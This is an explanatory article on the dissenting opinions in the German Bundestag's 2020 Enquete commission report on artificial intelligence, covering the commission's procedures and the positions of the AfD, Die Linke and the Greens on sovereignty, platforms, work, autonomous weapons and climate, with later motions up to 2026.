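# Dissenting opinions in the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

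## The commission, its report and how dissent was recorded

In October 2020 a commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, published a report of about 800 pages on artificial intelligence (AI). Nineteen members of parliament and 19 outside experts had worked on it for two years under the chair of Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat, and they made more than 230 recommendations, not all of them unanimously. Besides the majority's text, the report contains 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*), in which some members depart from that text or add to it, and 6 replies (*Repliken*) to dissenting opinions. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who both sat on the commission, give these two figures in a selection of passages from the report they compiled for trade unionists.

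The commission deliberately did not define AI and dealt mainly with systems that learn, according to the official English summary of its report (Bundestag, 2020). It thought that machines with anything like human abilities were very unlikely in the short or medium term, and looked at systems already in use or realistic within a few years. Its members therefore argued about matters such as access to data, software in personnel departments and the recommendation systems of online platforms.

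### What an Enquete commission is

An Enquete commission is a Bundestag body of members of parliament and outside experts that studies a broad subject and makes non-binding recommendations. The Bundestag introduced these commissions in 1969. Heyer and Liening (2004), in *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages*, trace them to a worry in the 1960s that parliament might come to depend on opinion polls and the expertise of interest groups while the ministries were building up their staff and advisory councils.

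The rules for these commissions are in § 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure (*GO-BT*); the constitution does not mention them. Under § 56, the Bundestag can set up a commission to prepare decisions on "extensive and significant" matters, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask for one. The parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*, each made up of members of one party or of allied parties) send their own members and agree on the experts, whom the president of the Bundestag then appoints. If they cannot agree, each group names experts in proportion to its strength. The recommended maximum is nine experts, but the groups may agree on more. According to Heyer and Liening, 11 to 13 was normal in the years before 2004, so the AI commission was a large one.

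Nothing in § 56 obliges the Bundestag or the government to act on a commission's recommendations. The Bundestag's rules committee, which interprets the rules of procedure, ruled in March 2000 that a commission may comment on a bill, but that its comment has only the standing of expert information and the committee in charge of the bill need not adopt it. In 2020, Green members of parliament asked what had become of the AI commission's early recommendations, and argued that a commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations. Their argument is in the preamble to their question, which is printed with the federal government's answer, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*.

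Neither the recommendations adopted by the commission's majority nor the dissenting opinions have legal force. A later parliament or government can use or ignore the arguments in either.

### Who sat on it

The Bundestag had six parliamentary groups in 2020. The CDU/CSU, the alliance of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, governed in coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD). The opposition consisted of the far-right AfD (Alternative für Deutschland), the free-market liberal FDP, the socialist Die Linke, and the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen), who grew out of the environmental movement and the East German civil rights movement.

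The commission divided most of its work among six project groups, and each wrote its own part of the report. The table combines seat numbers from EveryPolitician's *19th Bundestag* with a membership list from June 2020, the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

| Parliamentary group | Seats in the Bundestag | Experts on its side | Project group it chaired |
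|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 246 | Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek | Economy (Ronja Kemmer) |
| SPD | 153 | Sami Haddadin, Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller, Lothar Schröder | Work, education and research (René Röspel) |
| AfD | 94 | Boris Hollas, Knut Löschke | Media (Joana Cotar) |
| FDP | 80 | Aljoscha Burchardt, Andrea Martin | Mobility (Daniela Kluckert) |
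| Die Linke | 69 | Florian Butollo, Katharina Zweig | Government (Anke Domscheit-Berg) |
| Greens | 67 | Hannah Bast, Stefan Heumann | Health (Anna Christmann) |

Unlike a court's experts, the commission's experts were not neutral. Heyer and Liening, writing about Enquete commissions in general, say that the parliamentary groups look for people whose basic outlook supports their own position. These experts usually feel much less bound to a party line than the politicians do, and there are hard arguments even between politicians and experts on the same political side. Schröder is an example of how close the tie between expert and party could be. He was on the SPD's side, and until September 2019 he sat on the federal board of the service workers' union ver.di.

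The membership list also helps to explain who needed dissenting opinions. Each project group had 13 full members, including both politicians and experts: five on the CDU/CSU's side, three on the SPD's, two on the AfD's, and one each for the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens, who could also send a deputy. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD together had eight of the 13 places, but the CDU/CSU could lose an argument whenever the SPD sided with the opposition, which is probably part of why the largest governing group dissented too. Die Linke, with one full member, could hardly expect to win on a point where the coalition was united, and an opinion under its own name was the surest way to get its view into the report.

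### How the report is built

Chapter A summarizes the report, and Chapter B describes the commission's mandate and working methods. Chapter C, by far the longest, contains the findings and recommendations. It opens with the general part (*Mantelbericht*), which covers matters common to all fields: data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability and research. This part also covers AI and the coronavirus, because the pandemic began halfway through the commission's work. The reports of the six project groups follow in the order economy, government, health, work, mobility and media.

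The commission and its project groups met 94 times in all, by Schröder and Röspel's count, and mostly by video from spring 2020. The project groups wrote their parts first, and the whole commission then gathered the recurring themes into the general part. A disagreement that began in one project group could therefore recur in the general part, and again in the short version, where the commission had to choose which recommendations to present to readers with little time. The same objection may appear against several passages, and one opinion may cover more than one passage, so dividing the 71 dissenting opinions by the 230 recommendations would not give a rate of disagreement.

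### From a draft to a printed dissent

A project group member who could not accept a recommendation in the group's draft could first try to change the text. If that failed, the majority's version stood. The public saw that version first, because the commission published short summaries headed "provisional results" at the end of each phase of project work, while dissenting opinions were to come only with the final report.

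The economy group's summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), mentions in a footnote that a minority believed only AI that serves the common good deserves public support, not AI in general. The footnote does not name the members of this minority or give their reasons.

For the later project groups, the delay was about a month. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) announced the publication of the summaries on work, mobility and media on 25 September 2020. Three days later the commission presented its results in a livestream. The Bundestag's programme for the event, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), gave the six parliamentary groups half an hour in total for their own conclusions. The objections were not available in full until 28 October.

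The right to publish a dissenting opinion comes from rulings of the rules committee, as § 56 itself does not mention dissent. In 1994 the committee rejected the idea that a commission could submit an annotated collection of expert papers and hearing transcripts. Readers must be able to find the views of the commission and its minorities in text that the commission itself has written. In February 1998 the committee held that any single member may write a dissenting opinion on a final or interim report and have it made part of that report. The opinion must comply with the law and use parliamentary language, like any other paper before the Bundestag.

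Experts have this right on the same terms as politicians. The committee confirmed in 1999 that all members of a commission have equal status, and Heyer and Liening list the right to dissent next to the rights to vote and to table motions. (The exceptions they give are minor: an expert may not chair a meeting and may join a delegation trip only in special cases.)

The 1998 ruling concerned commission members who have an advisory role but no vote. They too may write dissenting opinions, so the right to do so does not depend on having a vote. In a dissenting opinion, members argue against particular passages or add to them under their own names, whereas a vote against the report rejects all of it without recording why. A member can sign several dissenting opinions and still approve the report, and the AfD says it approved the report.

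The Bundestag's English summary names everyone who signed the three opinions on the short version. Two came from the CDU/CSU and one from Die Linke, and politicians and experts signed all three together. The CDU/CSU's opinion on data was signed by eight members of parliament and six of the seven experts on its side, with the expert Sebastian Wieczorek listed first. Its opinion on the chapter "People and society" and on the media group's recommendations about media markets was signed by the same eight politicians but only four experts. The three who did not sign, Filipović, Klüwer and Müller-Lietzkow, were the only CDU/CSU experts who had worked in the media group. Their absence does not prove that they liked the majority's text, but it is a good reason not to read an opinion "from the CDU/CSU" as the view of everyone the CDU/CSU had brought in.

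Three people signed Die Linke's opinion, which is on the chapter "Business and work": the members of parliament Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti, and the expert Florian Butollo. Tatti and Butollo had followed the drafting as Die Linke's full member and deputy in both the economy group and the work group.

Finally, members who wanted to defend a passage against a dissenting opinion could write a reply, which the report also prints. They did so only six times, so most of the 71 opinions have no reply, and readers usually have to infer from the main text why the majority was not persuaded.

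### Where the members disagreed most

The Bundestag debated the report on 5 November 2020, eight days after its publication. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020) lists it as an *Unterrichtung*, a paper for parliament's information, with no accompanying motion from any parliamentary group. Parliament had sometimes voted on motions when debating earlier Enquete reports. In September 1994, the plenary rejected two Green motions on a commission report about farming and the climate, according to the Bundestag's handbook chapter *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014).

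Fifteen members of parliament spoke in the 2020 debate: four each for the CDU/CSU and the SPD, two each for the AfD, the FDP and the Greens, and Sitte for Die Linke. The experts, who made up half of the commission, took no part, so the speeches are evidence of what the parliamentary groups thought and only indirectly of what the dissenting opinions contain.

Kolbe, who opened the debate, said there was strong consensus on the part on health. Sitte said the conflict was sharpest in the project groups on work and on the economy. Kolbe had some reason, as chair, to stress harmony, but she had sat in the health group herself, as had Sitte. Sitte relied on her colleagues for her account of the work and economy groups, though it fits the opinion she had signed with them.

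Despite sharp conflict in the work group, the resulting text was not hostile to labour. Schröder compared the commission's results with 21 demands made by his union and found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which concerned state-funded part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers. He was judging a report he had helped to write, and several of the demands are so general (AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards) that few members would have opposed them. Still, his comparison suggests that the majority had moved some way towards the unions on work, and that Die Linke was asking for more.

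In the short version, three of the seven chapters of selected recommendations have a footnote announcing a dissenting opinion. They are the chapters on data, on business and work, and on people and society. The chapters on research, sustainability, education and regulation have no such footnote. For regulation, at least, this is misleading, because the commission wrote in the body of that chapter that its members had disagreed over sorting AI systems into risk classes, which would put stricter duties on systems that can do more harm.

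## The AfD: digital sovereignty and free speech online

Peter Felser, the AfD's first speaker in the debate of 5 November 2020, said that his group had approved the commission's report and added several opinions of its own. He called the report only the lowest common denominator of the parliamentary groups and a first step on a long road. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) also reports that every group approved the report except Die Linke, which abstained.

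According to the Bundestag's record of the debate, Stefan Sauer (CDU/CSU) said that the commission had "lost" both the AfD and Die Linke, and blamed them for much of the more than 90 pages of dissenting opinions. Daniela Kluckert (FDP), who had chaired the project group on mobility, said that the AfD had not written a line or held a single discussion in that group. Both were attacking a political opponent, and Kluckert could speak only for her own project group.

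In his speech, Felser named four priorities that the AfD had brought into the commission: digital sovereignty and security, civil rights and free speech, education, and the protection of small and medium-sized firms (the *Mittelstand*). The AfD made more concrete proposals in two motions it put to the Bundestag in 2020, separately from the commission's report.

### Europe's own hardware, software and networks

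Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or Europe to run its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Felser thought Europe had lost it. He said that Germans use American laptops, search with Google, shop on Amazon and argue about politics on American platforms, while Chinese networks carry the data. He argued that unless Europe stopped being a "digital colony", little would remain of the opportunities the commission saw in AI.

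Felser shared the commission's goal of a value-based, human-centred European AI. He argued that it can work only if Europe has its own competitive hardware and software, and that Europe also needs its own networks.

He did not explain why values should depend on who makes the equipment. The most plausible reason is that a foreign supplier can change a system, stop delivering it or collect data through it, and European lawmakers may be unable to prevent this. But existing law applies to AI systems, as the commission pointed out in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint. Germany can impose data protection or liability rules on American software without making its own chips.

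The project group on media gave Felser some support, however. Its summary, which the Bundestag published in September 2020, listed two weaknesses of Germany's position: data protection law is usually harder to enforce against providers from outside the EU, and AI applications in German media often depend on those providers. So European technology would help where enforcement fails, which is a weaker claim than Felser's. European technology would also not protect people from a European government that misused it, a danger the AfD itself stressed.

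Hardly anyone in the debate opposed a European AI. Sauer also wanted one and pointed to cooperation with France. Danyal Bayaz (Greens), however, objected to treating the United States and China as equally distant from Europe, and wanted the next great technological project to be a joint one with the Americans. Felser, by contrast, saw dependence on American companies as the problem.

Felser did not estimate the cost of his plan or say what Europe should build first. The two motions contain no programme for chips or networks either. The AfD's motion on AI in public administration, *Digitaler Staat für mehr Nachhaltigkeit* (Cotar, Schulz and Espendiller, 2020), proposed that the government secure Germany's "national and technological sovereignty" mainly by training more specialists, stopping them from leaving for other continents, recruiting others from abroad and supporting firms that build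 AI for the state. It mentioned Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan for a shared data infrastructure, only as an initiative that the media had already criticized heavily.

### A central campus, and help for smaller firms

Felser called Germany's scientists, technicians and engineers the only raw material the country can extract, and argued that this made education indispensable. The AfD's main proposal on education was a central AI campus. Marc Jongen, the party's second speaker in the debate, called it a "German MIT", after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and promised to keep pressing for it although the other groups had rejected it.

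The Bundestag research committee's report on the motion, *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021), sets out the AfD's reasoning. Germany already had the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the largest of its kind in the world by staff and external funding. But MIT had set aside $1 billion for a new AI park, Beijing was building one for $2 billion, and Germany was funding its institutes without coordination. The AfD argued that the government preferred a decentralized network because it had consulted experts from many separate institutes, who would predictably favour spreading the money among them.

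The case for a single site was that ideas across disciplines often begin in informal talk between scientists, and that a famous name attracts top researchers. (At one point the motion speaks of several campuses with one as the "lighthouse", which rather weakens the case.) The AfD wanted:

- funding at a rate tied to gross domestic product;
- a site chosen for its existing networks, preferably in the south or south-west;
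- a significant share of the 100 new AI professorships the government had announced, with attractive pay;
- teaching in fields such as medicine, energy and the humanities, and research on how AI changes society and work;
- a coordinating role for all current AI research in Germany, with a focus on applications for the *Mittelstand*.

On 18 November 2020 all five other groups voted against the motion in committee. The CDU/CSU said that Germany already had five competence centres and should develop them at European level. The SPD agreed that AI research needed more resources, but thought a different pay system for academics would be hard to put into practice and noted that the commission had recommended networking. Die Linke accused the AfD of adopting the government's story that Germany alone must compete with China and the United States, and wanted decentralized funding for particular missions.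 The Greens said that any independent path had to start from strong European cooperation. The FDP's recorded statement discusses the commission's report and gives no reason for rejecting the campus.

The objection about Europe seems the most damaging, because Felser had told the Bundestag two weeks earlier that Europe had a sovereignty problem, yet the campus was a national response. It is harder to say whether one large site produces better research than several smaller ones. The AfD cited innovation research only in general terms, and the committee's report includes no comparison of the two models from either side.

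In the same meeting, the SPD called a claim in one of the AfD's dissenting opinions intolerable. According to the SPD, the AfD had written that asylum seekers with a university degree have a lower IQ than German pupils at a *Realschule*, a middle-tier secondary school. The committee's report gives only the SPD's paraphrase, without the AfD's wording or a reply from the party.

Felser's fourth priority was the *Mittelstand*, which he credited with earning Germany's prosperity. He said it needed effective protection from the big international technology companies and help in adopting AI. Jongen called for tax relief and less bureaucracy for AI start-ups. He thought AI would inevitably destroy millions of jobs, and that policy should ensure that as many new ones appear, above all in Germany. Cotar and her colleagues wanted the state to use its buying power, and asked for a review of procurement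 law and balanced support for start-ups, smaller firms and large ones.

These measures would help firms use AI but do little to protect them from Google or Amazon. That is more a matter for competition law. Some AfD members applauded when Hansjörg Durz (CDU/CSU) presented the coalition's competition reform in the debate and said that many small companies should benefit from AI, not just a few large ones.

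### Who may filter what people say

Felser argued that AI systems can suppress unwelcome statements and shut unwelcome authors out of public debate altogether. He called this a "dangerous weapon" and did not want it in the hands of foreign companies or the German government.

As an example, he said that Twitter had temporarily blocked the sitting US president the day before, on election day. Durz described what appears to be the same incident more mildly, saying that Twitter had put a warning on a post in which the president accused his opponent of stealing the election. A warning is much less restrictive than a block, but it still shows that a company can influence how a president's words reach the public.

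The AfD's Joana Cotar chaired the project group on media, but the group's summary states the majority's position. The majority was more sceptical of filters than Felser's speech might suggest. The group considered two uses.

The first was copyright. Filters can already detect quite reliably whether an uploaded film or song matches a reference copy, even after someone has mirrored it or added noise, but they cannot reliably detect whether the upload is illegal, because that depends on context and licences. The group therefore strongly advised against routine use of upload filters without human control, citing the protection of free expression.

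The other use was detecting hate speech. According to the group, German law required platforms to delete or block suspected illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and platforms relied partly on algorithms to do so. The group considered these algorithms unreliable at handling irony, allusion, exaggeration, parody and quotation. It accepted that software could pre-sort posts and wanted research to improve how such software interprets context, but insisted that filters must never automatically block unobjectionable comments.

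Most of the majority's objection concerns harmful errors, such as mistaking parody for hatred, and a better filter would make fewer of them. Felser's objection was about power. It would apply even to a filter that made no mistakes, because such a filter would remove exactly what its owner wanted removed. Language models have become much better at interpreting text in context since 2020, which weakens the majority's objection but not Felser's.

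The two positions overlap. The majority listed the outsourcing of law enforcement to algorithms or private companies as a risk, and it devoted much of its summary to the platforms' power. It noted that platforms choose posts to hold users' attention, and that users, researchers and regulators cannot see how. It welcomed a new treaty between the German states that would oblige platforms to disclose their criteria for selecting and presenting content. It also recommended stronger state media regulators, a binding limit on the personal data used for political advertising, and access to platform data for researchers, journalists and market regulators.

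The majority mainly wanted research, because there had been no systematic study in Germany or Europe of whether social media create filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Durz promised that the coalition would try to write research access into the law on illegal posts. Other proposals were vague. For example, Hoffmann points out that the group suggested a possible digital tax to preserve media diversity but didn't say what it should look like.

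Felser did not say who should decide about illegal posts if neither companies nor the government may do so. Courts could decide, but they work much more slowly than posts spread. The majority did answer this question, leaving the decision to platforms under disclosure rules and with people checking the software. It is unclear whether such rules are strong enough, and the Greens demanded clear rules for social media in their own dissenting opinion.

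### The state as a user of AI

Jongen expanded on the half of the argument about the government. He quoted the commission's demand that AI serve human well-being and dignity and benefit society. He said no one would object to that, but asked who defines the benefit. He pointed to China, where the state punishes misconduct with penalties ranging from travel restrictions to the end of a career. To show that Germany was also at risk, he cited a Christian Democrat in the Bremen state parliament who wanted to make the government's coronavirus warning app compulsory, with fines. A CDU/CSU member called the comparison crazy.

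The example from Bremen is weak evidence because it was one state politician's proposal and concerned a contact-tracing app, which is hardly a case of AI. Jongen's point about the wording is better, since a government can present almost any monitoring as a benefit to society, though the AfD had approved that wording.

In their motion, Cotar and colleagues favoured faster use of AI in public administration, where Germany ranked 26th of 28 European countries for the use of online services. As safeguards, they asked for a right for citizens to opt out of AI-supported procedures, labels on procedures that AI influences, and regular checks by staff for discrimination. They also wanted AI systems to have no discretion and the government to take account of the systems' different risk classes.

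The demand about discretion fits the commission's legal analysis. In passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission reasoned that courts must be able to review how an authority used its discretion, and that a learning system is therefore unsuitable for discretionary decisions if nobody can inspect how it reaches its results.

The AfD was not consistent on sustainability and non-discrimination. Cotar's motion of September 2020 has "more sustainability" in its title and calls for AI that does not discriminate. Two months later the AfD told the research committee that debates about non-discriminatory algorithms and sustainability were ideologically motivated and no basis for an independent AI policy. Before the commission published its report, Cotar and her colleagues had also asked the government to take binding account of the commission's results.

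### The AfD on regulation in 2026

In June 2026 the AfD objected mostly to the costs of regulation. On 10 June the Bundestag's digital committee rejected two opposition motions on AI, with the AfD voting alongside the governing CDU/CSU and SPD.

The Greens wanted Germany to put the EU's AI Act into effect quickly, with a well-staffed and independent supervisor. According to the Bundestag committee's report, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026), the AfD called their motion a small case of false labelling, meant to create yet more advisory boards for civil society. Die Linke wanted the government to resist any loosening of the Act. The Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026) records the AfD's objection that Die Linke's proposal would slow competition, innovation and efficiency.

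Neither statement mentions surveillance, although the Greens' motion would have ruled out AI-based biometric identification in public places. The Greens also told the committee that a compulsory register of AI in public administration was necessary. In 2020 Cotar and her colleagues had asked for something similar, a complete online atlas of such projects. The AfD's recorded reasons are a sentence or two long, and a vote against a motion does not show that a group opposes everything in it. Still, the AfD had called for "resistance" to AI surveillance in 2020, and in 2026 it neither supported nor commented on a specific limit.

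Sovereignty remains an AfD theme, in a more European form than the campus. *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern* (Kaufmann, Bernhard et al.), a motion from the current parliamentary term, calls for a European AI project modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. In 2020, Cotar and her colleagues had listed an "Airbus of AI" among the announcements of a government they accused of failing to deliver. The national strand continues in *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* (Rehm, Teske et al.), which calls for a "national" push to the top of the digital world. In July 2026, *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission* (Renner, Frömming et al., 2026) proposed a new Enquete commission, this time on the information and communication order.

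## Die Linke and the Greens: the common good, work, weapons and social media

Petra Sitte, deputy leader of Die Linke's parliamentary group, explained why the group abstained on the commission's report in a press release that Hoffmann quotes. She said the report lacked proposals for basing AI on a different European idea of social and democratic values, and complained that the commission had defined Germany's own development only in competition with the United States and China. She disagreed with this *Standortlogik*, the practice of judging a policy by what it does for Germany as a place to do business.

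She gave her fullest account of the group's objections in a speech during the Bundestag debate of 5 November 2020 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020). The speech is separate from the dissenting opinion she had signed and is much broader than that opinion's subject, the chapter on business and work. She said that everyone on the commission accepted that AI would change society, but that Die Linke had to push repeatedly for the common good and that the majority ended up following the logic of a market worth billions. She expected AI to deepen existing social conflicts.

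### Which AI deserves public money

The argument had begun in the project group on the economy. In the group's provisional summary of December 2019, published by the Bundestag, the majority called for more targeted AI funding with a lot of state money, above all for start-ups, applied research, smaller firms and infrastructure. A footnote gives the view of an unnamed minority that wanted to fund only AI that serves the common good.

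Die Linke's members of the group may have belonged to this minority, but so may members from other parties, and Sitte's own wording was milder. She asked for a balance between the common good and economic interests. (Two pages later, another footnote does name the SPD and the Greens, who rejected the idea that the protection of personal data is an obstacle in Germany and Europe.)

The members of the economy group also disagreed about whether AI systems are neutral, an "empty shell". If they are, the state can fund AI broadly and regulate its use later. But if developers build their values into a system, choosing what to fund already means choosing between values, and the minority's condition makes more sense. The commission leans towards the second view in the general part of its report. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, it wrote that technology always carries its developers'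 values, and that the people who train learning systems matter even more here than those who program them.

The majority did not reach the same conclusion as the minority, though. The economy group's final text recommends support for uses of AI that promise a benefit to society *or* lasting potential for creating value, so a profitable system does not also have to benefit society. Elsewhere the majority came closer to Die Linke. It wanted public money for AI that could help society but struggles to find a market, and a social innovation fund for fields such as education, health and consumer protection.

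A strict common-good test would have been hard to apply. Officials would have had to judge the social benefit of basic research before anyone knew its uses, and of ordinary business software that mainly makes a firm more productive.

Sitte's complaint about competition has firmer support in the text. The economy group called for an independent European path, but described its aim as sustainable AI that can compete with the United States and China. It also compared the €3 billion that Germany planned to spend by 2025 with the €12.8 billion planned by a single Chinese city and the up to €16 billion planned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

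Daniela Kluckert (FDP) accused Die Linke of refusing a compromise after the others had taken up many of its demands. When Stefan Sauer (CDU/CSU) complained about the many pages of dissent, Jan Korte of Die Linke called out that this was part of the job, and Tatti said that her group was not obliged to agree with the CDU/CSU on everything. These replies are good defences of writing dissenting opinions but weaker defences of abstaining, since the AfD had also dissented and still approved the report.

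### Platforms, work and binding rules

Sitte doubted that individual AI products made in Germany could compete with the concentrated power of the data economy. She described two models she did not want: a Chinese one, with total political surveillance, and an American one, in which companies exploit data on every part of private life and monitor their employees. She instead wanted European cooperation and quick, strict regulation of an opaque market dominated by a few platforms.

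The majority largely shared Sitte's diagnosis. It wrote that companies with large stores of data are increasingly hard to challenge because competitors cannot get at the data, and it wanted competition law to set clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms. It also wanted to make it legally safer for smaller companies to pool their data so that they could compete. She had little faith in that kind of solution.

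On social division, the economy group hoped that by 2030 AI would not have made incomes and wealth in Germany significantly more unequal, and that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would even have fallen. It also hoped that working hours and commutes would be shorter, and that staff would accept AI, partly because they had a say in how their employers designed and introduced it. Die Linke could hardly object to this outcome, but Sitte argued that the existing economic system, with what she called its unchecked ideology of growth, would produce the opposite unless politicians changed it.

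The majority did call for updating co-determination, the German system that gives employees and their works councils a say in company decisions. In the summary of the work group's results, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), the majority recommended concentrating on the essential framework and enabling the bodies that set norms to shape AI themselves, because its uses were so varied and changed so fast. This leaves a lot to negotiation in individual companies and industries, where employees' bargaining power varies. Sitte also wanted stronger social security, but the majority seems not to have gone as far, since Schröder found only partial agreement with his union's demand that platform operators pay into statutory social insurance.

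Sitte called for binding ethical standards, while the majority's proposals on ethics were mostly softer. They included a professional ethic for software developers, better training, dialogue, and a code modelled on the one for good corporate governance, against which companies and authorities could measure their own conduct. One proposal used the word "binding", but it concerned transparency about which ethical principles an organization has and how it applies them, so an organization with weak principles could still comply.

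She also wanted regulation to become stricter as risks rise and thought the commission should have done more work on this. She pointed to existing risk-class models for sensitive areas such as health care, finance and social institutions. The commission had gone quite far in this direction for the state's own systems. Its project group on government, chaired by Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke, recommended that authorities always assign a risk class to machine-learning systems and base transparency duties on that class. In the general part of its report, the commission was more cautious about AI as a whole, warning against placing all AI systems under suspicion and seeking to limit requirements to high-risk uses.

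### Condemning autonomous weapons or banning them

The project group on government also dealt with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its members agreed on an international *Ächtung* (condemnation or outlawing) of these weapons. The term can cover anything from a political declaration to a treaty. The members disagreed about whether negotiations should aim at a ban, and the report's main text records this disagreement. It adds that the work was harder because autonomous weapons had no generally accepted international definition.

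Sitte found the term *Ächtung* much too vague, although she conceded that it was common in international negotiations. She wanted the commission to demand that the German government call for an immediate ban as the starting point of negotiations. Die Linke and some Greens applauded when she said that her group wanted no "autonomous Terminator systems".

A government committed to *Ächtung* could present a non-binding joint declaration as a success, while one committed to a ban would have to seek a treaty. A country that opens negotiations by asking only for condemnation is also unlikely to end up with a ban.

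The argument for the softer term is that it may keep more states in the talks. According to the anti-militarist research institute IMI (2019), states had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, first by hearing experts and from 2017 in a group of government experts. They had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and no prospect of agreeing on one. IMI still saw some use in the talks, because they could win more states over to regulation or *Ächtung*, if necessary outside the convention. A German call for a ban would not have quickly changed the positions of the states that opposed a mandate, but it could have strengthened the group willing to go ahead without them.

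Either approach needs a definition of autonomous weapons. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment that the Deutscher Bundestag published a week before the commission's report, has a chapter on delimiting the subject that begins with attempts at a definition. A written question to the government on AI weapons, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, raises the same problem. The questioners could not see where the line between fully and partly autonomous systems runs in actual weapons. They said that deciding when a weapon is no longer under any human control is a philosophical question, not a technical one, and argued that such formulas harm the cause of *Ächtung*. They have a point, because someone nearly always decides to deploy a weapon, so a condemnation or ban limited to weapons outside *any* human control might cover hardly any of them.

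Schröder viewed the result much more favourably than Sitte did. One of his union's demands was that autonomous weapons "must be banned", and he marked it as fully met. That is hard to reconcile with the passage on the disagreement, which he and René Röspel reprint in the same document. He may have read *Ächtung* as a ban, as many German speakers would, which tends to support Sitte's complaint that the term is vague. He had sat on the project groups on the economy and on work, so he did not take part in the government group's negotiations as a member.

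Die Linke later used the disputed word *Ächtung* itself, in the title of a question to the government, *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*. In it, Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić pointed out that such weapons had long been used in conflicts around the world, for example drones that track targets and use AI-based sensors to recognize types of target. The group may simply have adopted the government's term, so the title does not show that it had given up on a ban.

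### Asking the public too late

Sitte was also angry about how the commission had worked. She said the majority had put off involving the public for at least a year and a half, until there were results, and that this must never happen again in an Enquete commission. Anna Christmann of the Greens agreed that the online consultation had come "much too late". Mario Brandenburg of the FDP, who had applauded Sitte when she said this, said more participation would have been good.

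Brandenburg thought the Bundestag had missed its chance when it set up the commission, because it designed the report as a handout for parliament. He said the commission had talked about high technology for two years and then produced 800 pages of low technology, namely paper. He wanted a more modern form and more effect on the outside world. The communication he wanted could have come at the end of the commission's work, whereas Sitte wanted the public to influence the conclusions.

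The commission's timetable supports her point. According to the Bundestag's programme, viewers could submit questions live through a website at the commission's presentation on 28 September 2020, only a month before the final report appeared. The late start is also hard to reconcile with the advice of the commission's own project group on government, which recommended that authorities involve citizens' groups, welfare organizations and disability associations early, when they decide on the criteria and data for an AI system.

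### Die Linke's motions of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Die Linke drew on the report it had refused to approve to criticise the federal government, which by then included the Greens. Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and other members tabled a motion on the EU's planned AI law. They objected that the government was already using AI extensively without a legal framework and without applying the commission's recommendations for the public sector. The motion also called for particularly high standards of transparency and explanation, and for rights to have errors corrected.

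The motion was on the agenda of the digital committee's public session on 8 November 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung*, 2023). The committee's recommendation to the plenary followed six days later (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales*, 2023). Die Linke had framed the motion as an opinion under Article 23 of the constitution, which lets the Bundestag comment on European legislation before the government negotiates it. Such an opinion could influence policy more directly than a dissenting opinion, but it required a majority.

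Die Linke returned to the state's use of AI in March 2026. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), Sonja Lemke and colleagues argued that AI was no cure-all and carried great risks for society, which the federal administration in particular had to examine critically. In their motion, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, they cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as a warning that AI can make existing inequalities worse.

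A government-appointed commission on the welfare state had recently proposed using AI for discretionary decisions. This also concerned them, because it can be impossible to trace how an AI system reaches its results. The Enquete commission's majority had reasoned similarly in 2020, so on this point Die Linke was defending the majority's text. The digital committee nevertheless rejected the motion that June.

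### What the Greens won: climate and the pandemic

The Greens were much happier with the report. Christmann told the Bundestag that her group had pushed for separate chapters on AI for climate protection and on AI against the coronavirus, and had got both. She said AI could make wind power more productive and connected transport could lower emissions. But AI needs a lot of energy, so data centres have to run efficiently and on green electricity.

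The chapter on sustainability covers both the emissions AI causes and those it could save. It cites a 2019 magazine report that training a very large neural network once could emit more than 300 tonnes of CO2, about five times a car's lifetime emissions. It puts the power used by a self-driving car's computers at around 2,500 watts, or 10 to 20 percent of the power needed for driving. The commission recommended a study of how much CO2 AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport, more support for efficient computing, and disclosure of the electricity and resources that AI technologies use over their life cycle. It also wanted binding rules for sustainable production and the recovery of raw materials.

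Sitte thought the commission had done less for the climate than was necessary and possible. Most of the recommendations concern research, funding or disclosure, while Die Linke wanted AI to contribute to a social and ecological transformation of the economy. The Greens asked for less in this debate. They wanted AI to help cut emissions and to consume less itself, and by that standard the chapter was a success.

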